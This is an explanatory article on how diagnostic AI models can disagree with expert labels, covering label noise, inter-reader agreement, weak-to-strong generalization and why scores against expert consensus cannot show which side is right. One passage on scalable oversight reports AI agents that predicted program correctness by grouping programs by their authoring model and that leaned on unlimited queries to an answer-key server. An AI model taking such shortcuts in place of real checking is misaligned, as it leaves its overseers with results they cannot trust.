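# When a diagnostic AI disagrees with the experts who labelled its data: telling a better disease category from an error

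## Expert labels and the ways a model can depart from them

A diagnostic AI model takes in medical data, such as an X-ray or a tissue slide, and outputs a diagnosis or its probability. Developers usually train the model on cases labelled by doctors and test it on other cases labelled the same way, so any disagreement with the doctors' label counts as the model's mistake. But doctors overlook things, and they sometimes define a disease in a way that later evidence does not support. In some of these disagreements the model's diagnosis is therefore correct, and a few may point to a better way of dividing up a disease. Many others are plain errors by the model, and anyone who has to act on a disagreement needs a way to tell which kind it is.

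One such disagreement arose in Aberdeen in May 2023, when Yvonne Cook, who was in her sixties, had a routine mammogram. Two human readers examined it, as is standard in the British screening programme, but neither their readings nor the usual procedure for settling differences led to a recall. An AI system running alongside them marked the image as suspicious, and the clinic called her back. A scan and a consultant confirmed a small grade 2 lobular cancer, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

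Her case was one of many. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system read the mammograms of 10,889 women and flagged 1,345 that routine double reading had passed. Human reviewers re-examined all of these and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. If the original readers' decisions had been used as the labels, the flags for all 11 would have been counted as false alarms. The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, mostly because the area had not changed since the woman's previous mammogram or because it looked benign. They were probably right about nearly all of them, but the three-year follow-up needed to confirm this is not yet available.

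### How diagnostic labels are made

The *target condition* is the disease or state that a test is meant to detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for deciding whether a patient has it, and machine-learning papers usually call its result "ground truth". For a breast lump, the reference standard can be a biopsy. Often, though, the best available method is an expert reading the same image that the model is given. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the label came from a human reading of the same image, or its origin could not be established.

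*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that most diagnostic studies cannot determine the target condition with certainty, and may therefore show only how well a test agrees with the reference standard. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) recommends using the term "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard.

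Labels cost least when a single reader provides them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 167 sets of eye images that developers had used to test AI products. One grader had labelled 17% of the sets, two graders 26%, and three or more 25%; for the rest, the number was missing. Gitau (2026) observes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the diagnostic standard.

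A *consensus label* is one that several experts set by agreement, vote or discussion. The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Gitau objects that voting hides doubt, because a case that split the readers two to one gets the same label as one on which all three agreed. The readers can also discuss the cases. In one recent project, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists labelled each photograph alone, then reconsidered the disputed ones after seeing each other's answers, and a senior ophthalmologist decided any that remained in dispute.

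Developers usually label very large datasets by running software that extracts diagnoses from the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care, because paying a panel to read 300,000 X-rays would cost too much. Each label therefore comes from one doctor's report rather than a consensus, although papers often treat it as ground truth.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased people who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose experts label 10 of 1,000 women as having breast cancer. A test that flags 8 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if it also flags 99 of the other 990, its specificity is 90%. Both numbers depend on the reference standard, here the experts' labels. If the experts missed two cancers and both were among the 99 apparent false alarms, the test found 10 of 12 cancers, a sensitivity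 of 83%.

For comparing readers with each other, raw agreement is misleading, because two people who both call most images normal will agree often by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 20 of 100 X-rays abnormal and agree on 84 of the 100. If each had picked 20 at random, they would have agreed on about 68, since $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Kappa is then $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's version of kappa handles more than two readers. On a commonly used verbal scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

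### How far experts agree

Specialists reach roughly moderate agreement on hard material. Lami, Bychkov and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming the Interobserver Variability in Lung Adenocarcinoma Subtyping*, cut slides of a common lung cancer into 4,702 small patches. They asked 18 pathologists (17 lung experts and one trainee) to name the growth pattern in each patch or mark it as free of cancer. These patterns help predict relapse and survival. All 18 gave the same answer on 1,742 patches, or 37%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.58.

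The 37% rate of unanimous agreement overstates how well the pathologists agreed on cancer subtypes, because in 1,520 of the unanimous patches the shared answer was "no carcinoma cells". They all named the same subtype on only 222 patches, under 5% of the total, and 180 of those showed the easily recognised "solid" pattern. They never agreed unanimously on two of the standard patterns, lepidic and papillary. But unanimity is a strict test, since a single dissenter among 18 people breaks it, so kappa is the fairer summary. Kappa fell to 0.34 when 15 of the pathologists judged whole cases and had to name the dominant pattern.

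In breast biopsies, pathologists disagree with expert labels more often over borderline abnormalities than over invasive cancer. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 biopsy slides, and researchers compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three leading specialists. The diagnoses matched in 75% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer without being cancer. The test set held more borderline slides than ordinary practice does, so everyday agreement is likely to be higher. The three specialists had agreed unanimously on only 180 of the full set of 240 slides before they met to discuss them. On one slide, two of the three had missed a tiny focus of invasion, which they accepted at the meeting. On 17 slides where the specialists had at first disagreed, their final label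 differed from the participants' most common diagnosis.

So a consensus depends partly on who is on the panel. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Two separate panels of three radiologists labelled the same 1,100 chest X-rays, first independently and then through rounds of anonymous written discussion. The table gives the agreement between the two panels as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and also has a maximum of 1.

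| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting helped with every finding. Discussion added a lot for fractures and oedema but almost nothing for the other findings. On one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, both panels discussed the case and reached opposite conclusions.

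Labels that software extracts from reports are even less reliable. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, showed two radiologists 120 images from each of two widely used public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. The sample took 20 images for each of six labels, so these rates do not apply to the collections as a whole. Some of the disputes reflect ordinary disagreement between readers, since the radiologists differed from each other on about a fifth of the images. But in 64 of the 70 CheXpert cases that at least one of them disputed, the original report supported the radiologists' reading, and the label was wrong because the software had misread the text. In one case a radiologist had written "No focal consolidation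 to suggest pneumonia", and the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

### Three kinds of departure

Duggan and colleagues traced disagreements between radiologists to three causes: detection (one reader did not see the finding), threshold (both saw it, but one thought it too slight to count) and classification (both saw it but called it different things). A model can depart from a consensus label in much the same ways.

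A model may apply the experts' own category more consistently than they do. Rib fractures are the clearest example. Individual radiologists missed a broken second rib on one of the X-rays but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, and the panel whose discussions Duggan and colleagues traced case by case eventually labelled every disputed fracture "present". A model that reliably found such fractures would score worse against a single reader who missed them, or against a majority vote decided by two readers who missed them, even though it used the same definition of "fracture" as the radiologists.

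A model may also rank patients from healthy to ill in the same order as the experts but use a different cut-off for calling them ill. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off; the Aberdeen system came with four settings from its vendor. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a different mammography model silently at two London services. At one of them, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, without changing how the model scored mammograms, and over the following weeks the model's rate was 6.7%, against 4.7% for the human reader. Doctors' own disease categories contain cut-offs too. Gitau notes that a diagnosis of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, requires abnormal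 plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. A model that in effect used 8% would disagree with haematologists about patients between 8% and 10%, even if its cell counts matched theirs.

A model departs further from the experts when it uses a different category. It then groups patients whom the experts separate, or separates patients whom they group, and no change of cut-off removes the disagreement. Human experts also differ from one another in this way. Lami and colleagues sorted their pathologists by similarity of judgement and found two groups, and researchers later trained separate AI models on the two groups' labels. The groups disagreed mainly about one tumour, which the larger group called invasive mucinous and the smaller group called micropapillary or another type. A model trained on survival times could, for example, split the "acinar" lung tumours in two and merge one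 half with the "papillary" ones. If the new grouping predicted survival better, it would be a *conceptual improvement*, meaning a change to the boundary of a disease category that serves the purpose of the diagnosis better than the old boundary. But the new grouping could just as well be worse, or reflect the make of the scanner rather than disease.

Inconsistent labels and shifted thresholds can both look like a new category. A model with a low cut-off for oedema will flag many patients whom the experts call normal. These patients all have slightly congested lungs, so a researcher could easily mistake them for a group with a newly discovered condition. Varying the cut-off is a partial test. If nearly all the disagreements disappear at some setting, the difference was one of threshold. If they persist, the model may have a different category, but careless labels would produce the same result,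 since no cut-off can reproduce random mistakes. Systematic labelling errors are even harder to tell from a new category. The two radiologists accepted only 35% and 15% of the CheXpert pneumonia labels they saw. A model that recognised pneumonia as radiologists do would consistently disagree with most of those labels, and would seem to have its own definition of the disease.

Even good data sometimes leave it unclear why a model disagreed with the experts. Kelly and colleagues also tested their model on old mammograms from 115,973 women with 39 months of follow-up. It flagged 25% of the women whom the screening service had cleared but whose cancer was found before their next screening. Flagging women at random at the model's overall rate would have caught about 6.5%. In 58% of the cancers the model flagged, it had marked the exact place where the tumour was later found, which suggests that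 a lesion was already there and the readers had missed it or thought it too faint. The rest could also have come from a model that had learned to recognise breasts at high risk of cancer rather than visible cancer, and some could have been chance.

### Why diagnosis makes a useful test case

The same problem arises outside medicine wherever an AI system may be more accurate than the people who judge its work. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. These methods are hard to test because the tasks that matter most usually have no answer key against which to compare the supervisor's verdict and the system's output.

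Diagnostic labels can sometimes be checked later against what happens to the patient, and this can change how accurate a model appears. In Kelly and colleagues' follow-up, the model's sensitivity was 0.91 when only cancers found by the screening itself counted as disease. It dropped to 0.54 when cancers that appeared over the following 39 months were also counted, because the model had missed many of those too. The first human reader's sensitivity on this fuller count was only 0.44, so the model had detected more of the cancers than the reader, though it also recalled somewhat more women (6.5% against 5.5%).

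Later evidence does not always settle whether a diagnosis was right. Mild oedema may clear up within days and leave nothing to check the diagnosis against, and treatment alters the course of a disease that would otherwise have settled the question. A biopsy can prove that a tumour was present but not that it would ever have harmed the patient, which is the problem of overdiagnosis.

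## How a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from

A model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them, but most models don't reproduce them perfectly. A model can become more accurate than its labels in four ways. It can average out readers' random mistakes, learn from a test or an outcome instead of a reader's opinion, group patients by similarity without any labels, or draw on knowledge from earlier training.

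### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose five radiologists each read an X-ray correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

With larger panels, the majority vote is even more accurate. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper limit of $2e^{-n(1-2e_r)^2/2}$ on the majority's error rate, for $n$ randomly chosen labellers with an average error rate of $e_r$. If that average is 20%, the limit is about 2% for 25 labellers and 0.02% for 50.

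A model can get much the same benefit from cases that only one person has labelled. It gives similar diagnoses to similar images, so its diagnosis of a rib fracture reflects the labels that many readers gave to similar-looking fractures. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proved that with a fixed budget it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples repeatedly, provided the labellers are good enough. Its method also estimates each labeller's reliability by comparing their labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. This identifies careless labellers, but it would also give a low reliability rating to a reader who kept seeing something real that the others missed.

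Why do random mistakes leave the model's diagnosis intact? Let $p$ be the probability that a patient with a given image has the disease. If false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, the best rule is to diagnose disease whenever $p$ is above ½. Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the image and whatever the true answer. The share of such patients whose label reads "disease" is then

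$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below ½, $q$ is above ½ exactly when $p$ is. With 20% of labels wrong, a true probability $p$ of 70% gives a $q$ of 62%, and 40% gives 44%. A model that learns $q$ will give probabilities that are too close to 50%, but it will draw the boundary in the right place.

The argument assumes plenty of data and a suitable learning method. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that deep networks trained on labels with symmetric noise approach the best possible classifier as the data grow. Cannings, Fan and Samworth flipped 30% of the labels in a simulation in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), where the best possible error rate was 7.0%. Two common methods came close to that rate with large samples. A third, linear discriminant analysis, had a higher error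 rate no matter how many cases it was trained on, because one class was nine times as common as the other.

Readers also often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose they miss 40% of fractures but never report one that isn't there. Then $q = 0.6p$, and a model with a cut-off of 50% will report a fracture only when the true probability exceeds 83%. The model still ranks patients correctly, since $0.6p$ rises with $p$, and lowering the cut-off to 30% makes it report a fracture whenever the true probability exceeds 50%. This is the threshold type of disagreement, and someone who knew the readers' miss rate could correct it without retraining the model.

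### Mistakes that readers share

Averaging fails when the same images mislead most readers. Suppose each reader misses four out of five fractures that lie behind the heart. A majority vote of five readers will catch only 6% of these fractures, compared with 20% for a single reader. A model trained on the same readers' labels will learn to call such images normal, and extra labels will only make it more confident.

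Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, measured how much this matters. They had an existing AI model, BiomedCLIP, label small patches of lymph-node tissue, half of which contained breast cancer that had spread. Its mistakes were systematic. It mislabelled 27.2% of the patches and tended to make similar mistakes on similar ones. For comparison, they flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random. They trained each network on 50,000 labels from one of these two sets, plus between 10 and 1,000 correct labels. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

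The networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 when the label mistakes were random, but only 0.84 to 0.85, roughly BiomedCLIP's own level, when the mistakes were BiomedCLIP's. Six network designs, the largest with 11 times as many parameters as the smallest, all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, so larger networks did not overcome this limit. A network trained on just 100 correct labels did slightly better, at 0.868. Training on 5,000 correct labels gave an AUC of 0.970, and adding BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels lowered it to 0.874.

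On chest X-rays the result was the opposite, and random mistakes did more harm than BiomedCLIP's, by about 0.03 to 0.04. Most of the findings in those X-rays were rare. If 20 patients in 1,000 have a finding, flipping 28% of the labels leaves about 14 true positives and 270 false ones. The boundary argument still holds in principle, but 5,000 images were probably too few for the networks to pick out the real cases. BiomedCLIP's labels only separated abnormal from normal X-rays, yet for most of the diseases the networks learned more from them than from the randomly flipped labels. A developer therefore cannot judge from the error rate alone how much damage the errors will do.

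### An experiment with five experts

In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested averaging on real experts' labels. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Five neuropathology experts each labelled the same 20,099 images of possible deposits. They could mark an image as showing a cored plaque, a diffuse plaque, amyloid in a blood vessel, or any combination of these. Average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.76 for vessel deposits, 0.50 for cored plaques and 0.46 for diffuse ones. Of the images that at least one expert labelled as cored, 44% got that label from only one expert and 11% from all five.

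*Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* compares models trained on each expert's labels with models trained on combined labels, which counted a finding as present if at least one, two, three, four or five experts had marked it. The two-of-five rule worked best. It is more permissive than a majority vote, so the model's advantage may come partly from the lower threshold and partly from averaging. The improvement over single-expert models was 12.6% to 26%, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the positive images with few false alarms. On diffuse plaques, which appeared in most of the images, the two approaches were about equal.

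The two-of-five model also did better when scored against individual experts' labels, which surprised the researchers. But in this first round they scored every model against each of the five experts and averaged the results, so a model trained on one expert's labels was judged mostly on how well it matched the other four. A second round, six months later, was stricter because it compared each single-expert model with new labels from its own expert. The two-of-five model still did better for vessel deposits but slightly worse for cored plaques, where the experts' habits differed most. About 4,000 of the 10,511 images that each expert labelled in this round were repeats from the first, so the round only partly tested the models on new patients.

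The experiment is good evidence that combining labels removes some of the quirks of individual experts. It cannot show that the model recognised amyloid more accurately than the experts did, because the same five experts supplied every answer key. If all five had mistaken some other deposit for a cored plaque, the model would have learned the mistake and scored better for repeating it. Wong and colleagues also combined the five single-expert models with five more trained on random labels, and performance hardly changed. This again shows that a system can easily discount random mistakes when it also has expert labels to learn from, but it could not discount a mistake in the expert labels themselves in the same way.

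### Learning from tests and outcomes

Developers can avoid the image readers' shared mistakes by training a model on labels that don't depend on those readers' opinions. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* describes models that use brain scans taken during life, along with clinical and genetic data, to predict which abnormal proteins and other damage an autopsy will find. A radiologist who overlooks a faint pattern on the scan doesn't affect the label, so the model can still learn that pattern. Labels can also come from molecular tests, later deaths or patients' reports of pain. One group used reported pain to train a model on knee X-rays.

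Training a model to predict survival could lead it to split the "acinar" lung tumours into two groups, because this training rewards the use of any visible feature that separates patients who die early from those who live long. Training on pathologists' labels would penalise the same split, and averaging the labels of any number of pathologists would not produce it.

Tests and outcomes have errors too. Autopsy findings depend on a pathologist reading slides, and Wong's five experts agreed only moderately on cored plaques. Death depends on age, treatment and other illnesses, so a model trained on deaths after a chest X-ray could learn to recognise frailty instead of lung disease. It might predict death very well but detect pneumonia poorly. Its disagreement with the radiologists would then be weak evidence about who was right, because the model would be estimating the risk of death while the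 radiologists were judging whether the patient had pneumonia.

### Finding groups without labels

A clustering algorithm receives no diagnoses. It describes each patient by a list of measurements, calculates how far apart the patients are, and groups those who are close together. If the share of abnormal plasma cells in thousands of patients formed two separate humps with a gap at 8%, that would be a reason, independent of any haematologist's judgement, to question the 10% cut-off for myeloma. Researchers have found groups of brain tumours this way using methylation, the chemical marks on DNA.

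Patients can be similar because they share a disease, an age group or a hospital, so a group of similar patients may not correspond to a disease. Many diseases also vary smoothly from mild to severe, and an algorithm set to find three groups will return three even if there are no gaps between them. Without labels to define the groups, they depend partly on the choice of measurements and on what counts as a large distance between patients.

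Groups in data can be real without being the ones a model is meant to find. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out which computer programs were correct. The agents grouped the programs by the language model that had written them, then identified which groups contained more correct programs. This helped them predict which programs were correct without checking whether any particular one worked. Grouping X-rays by hospital could predict pneumonia in the same way if one hospital admitted sicker patients.

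### Knowledge from pretraining

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. A pretrained model may already distinguish healthy from diseased tissue quite well. If so, the labels mainly need to indicate which distinction the developer wants. Researchers use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor.

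The name comes from an OpenAI experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small language model on correct answers. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could possibly do. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

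$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Training that reinforced the student's own confident predictions helped a lot on language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

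The student was still being rewarded for copying its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data it should copy them perfectly, and the gain in accuracy would vanish. In their experiments, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data, at least when the supervisor was much weaker. They also warn that future models may be better at predicting human mistakes than their student was at predicting a small model's mistakes. This warning already applies to diagnosis, because a model pretrained on millions of radiology reports could have learned what radiologists tend to overlook.

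### The disagreement inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's disagreement with its supervisor sets a minimum for its improvement. Let $t$ be the true score for a patient, such as the severity of oedema on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $w$ be the supervisor's score and $s$ the student's, and let $E$ stand for the average over all patients. Then

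$$E[(s-t)^2] \;\le\; E[(w-t)^2] - E[(s-w)^2]$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, with all three measured as average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof treats each possible way of scoring the patients as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their scores. The student can only reach some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth is one of the reachable points and that the reachable set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The student could therefore move straight towards the truth without leaving the set. If the angle at the student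 between the lines to the supervisor and to the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. But the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can get, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to such angles, gives the inequality.

Suppose two patients both have a true severity of 0.5, and their X-rays look the same to the student, so it must give them the same score. The supervisor scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The student fits these scores best by giving both patients 0.6. The supervisor's error is 0.05, the disagreement is 0.04 and the student's error is 0.01, which is exactly the limit set by the inequality. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it averages the supervisor's inconsistent scores. If the supervisor had given both patients 0.8, the student would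 have done the same, so there would have been no disagreement and no improvement in accuracy.

Now suppose the supervisor was right, and the true severities were 0.8 and 0.4. The student still predicts 0.6 for both, and the disagreement is still 0.04, but all of it is now the student's error. The inequality no longer applies, because the student cannot produce the true severities. Charikar and colleagues deliberately created this situation by swapping the roles of their strong and weak models. The disagreement then matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger one had learned the poorer representation.

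In diagnosis, the convexity condition holds when developers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer that outputs a score, which is common practice. It fails when they retrain the whole network, or when the output is a plain yes or no, since the average of a yes and a no is neither. This may not matter much, because when Charikar and colleagues simulated three non-convex versions, the gain still followed the disagreement closely. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with other measures of error and disagreement. Its guarantee covers the quality of the predicted probabilities, not the number of wrong diagnoses.

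The requirement that the student be able to represent the truth is the more serious problem. Whether a tumour has spread may depend on cells that the image does not show, in which case no model can always give the right answer from that image. Even if the best reachable student has an error of only 0.01, the correction terms in Charikar and colleagues' proof raise the limit in the example from 0.06 to more than 0.14, above the supervisor's own error of 0.10. In one of their tests on real molecules, supervisor error minus disagreement was −0.89, an impossible value for a squared error, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

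A hospital could measure how much its model disagrees with its radiologists without knowing who is right. But that measurement alone would not guarantee that the model is more accurate than they are. The hospital would also need to check whether the model is able to represent the correct diagnoses, which requires knowing the correct diagnosis for at least some patients.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

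Later work has mostly clarified when weak-to-strong training fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to training the student too long on the supervisor's labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors trained on data in which one group of cases was rare. With enough labels, the student always improved on its supervisor if that group was equally rare in the student's data. The gain shrank, and could disappear, as the group's shares in the two datasets diverged. A radiology department could easily have this problem if it trained its labelling model at one hospital and its student at another.

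*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) describes a model that outlines overlapping cell nuclei in brain images, trained on outlines that software had drawn. The model's error rate was 0.17, lower than the software's. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels, meaning labels from a less accurate source, generally still fall short of models trained on correct ones. To address this, it uses a model's internal activity to estimate which of the weak labels are right.

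Wen and colleagues achieved the largest recovery by having AI agents search for a better method. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents recovered 97% within five more days, and their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so their search relied heavily on those answers even though the student never trained on them. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger commercial model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

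A hospital that wanted to repeat such a search would need reliable answers for some of its own cases, from biopsies or follow-up. Training the model directly on those cases might work better. In Xu and colleagues' lymph-node experiment, 100 correct labels were more useful than 50,000 systematically flawed ones.

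## What a score against expert labels can and cannot show

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who have had a scan, 200 are ill. A panel of experts labels every scan, and its consensus has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The panel recognises 170 of the ill patients and misses 30. It correctly labels 760 of the 800 healthy patients and wrongly labels the other 40 as ill. So 70 of the labels are wrong, but nobody knows which.

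A model that diagnosed all 1,000 patients correctly would compare with the panel like this:

| | Panel: ill | Panel: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model: ill | 170 | 30 |
| Model: healthy | 40 | 760 |

The panel called 210 patients ill, and the model agreed about 170 of them. A researcher who treats the consensus as the truth will report a sensitivity of 170/210, or 81%, and a specificity of 760/790, or 96%. This scoring counts the 70 disputed cases as the model's errors, although the model is right in every one. A model that copied the consensus would score 100% on both measures while missing 30 ill patients. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct, computer diagnosis looks less accurate than it is.

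### Two models with the same score

A score of 81% and 96% doesn't show that a model has improved on its labels, because a much worse model can get the same score. We can make one by copying the panel's labels, then changing 40 of the 210 "ill" labels to "healthy" and 30 of the 790 "healthy" labels to "ill", all chosen at random. This noisy copy produces exactly the same table as the perfect model.

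Most of the changes make a correct label wrong. Only 40 of the 210 "ill" labels were wrong, so the 40 changes to "ill" labels correct $40 \times 40/210 \approx 7.6$ mistakes on average. The same calculation for the 30 changes in the other direction gives $30 \times 30/790 \approx 1.1$. The noisy copy is therefore right in only about 9 of the 70 disputed cases.

| | Score against the panel (sensitivity / specificity) | True accuracy (sensitivity / specificity) | Disputed cases it gets right |
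|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 81% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 70 of 70 |
| Noisy copy | 81% / 96% | 69% / 92% | about 9 of 70 |
| Exact copy | 100% / 100% | 85% / 95% | no disputed cases |

Kappa, overall accuracy and any other measure calculated from the four counts will also be the same for the perfect model and the noisy copy, so the score alone cannot show whether a model's disagreements with the experts are improvements or errors.

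When the model and the panel agree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the model is right in $k$ of $d$ disputed cases, it makes $2k - d$ fewer mistakes than the panel. Here $d$ is 70, so the perfect model makes 70 fewer mistakes than the panel and the noisy copy makes about 52 more. A model that was right in 35 of the 70 would match the panel. Scoring a model against the panel's consensus gives $d$ but not $k$, so it cannot show whether the model or the panel is more accurate.

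Knowing $d$ is still useful if we have an independent reason to trust the panel. A panel with 70 wrong labels can be wrong in at most 70 disputed cases, so a model that disputes 300 must be wrong in at least 230. A very low score against a good panel is therefore evidence of a bad model. But if the panel might have made at least as many mistakes as there are disputed cases, which is common for good models, $d$ alone can't show that the model is wrong in any of them.

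### Combining several tests into one standard

One alternative to relying on the panel alone is a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines the results of several imperfect tests into one diagnosis. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes the two basic rules. One counts a patient as diseased if any test is positive, and the other does so only if all tests are positive.

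The choice of rule can change the result a lot. Naaktgeboren and colleagues illustrate this with 100 patients tested for trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection, by a rapid test, culture and microscopy. If a positive result on either culture or microscopy counts as infection, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98%. If both must be positive, the same test results give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%.

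In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose the researchers add a blood test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, whose errors are independent of the panel's. Under the "any positive" rule, the composite finds 194 of the 200 ill patients, up from 170, but it also calls 116 healthy patients ill, up from 40. The perfect model's measured sensitivity therefore falls from 81% to 194/310, or 63%. Under the "all positive" rule, the model's measured sensitivity is 97% and its measured specificity is 93%, but the rule labels 64 ill patients healthy.

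Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, showed that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate, and that the results vary with disease prevalence. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the perfect model's measured sensitivity against the "any positive" composite would be 43% instead of 63%. Two hospitals with different disease prevalence could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model, even if they used the same composite.

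More tests help only if they catch each other's mistakes. A second panel reading the same scans will miss many of the same faint lesions, so it adds less than a blood test of similar accuracy. Naaktgeboren and colleagues also advise researchers to set the rule before the study and give every patient the same tests. Rechecking only the disputed cases, known as discrepant analysis, has its own biases.

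### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows who is ill

A latent class model does not treat any test as correct. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, which the researcher interprets as "ill" and "healthy". It then looks for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of test results. The simplest version assumes that the tests make their errors independently. Among ill patients, in other words, the panel's missing someone would not make the model any more likely to miss them too. With prevalence $\pi$, sensitivities $Se_1$ and $Se_2$ and specificities $Sp_1$ and $Sp_2$, the share of patients positive on both tests is then

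$$P(+,+) = \pi\, Se_1 Se_2 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

and similar expressions give the shares for the other three combinations.

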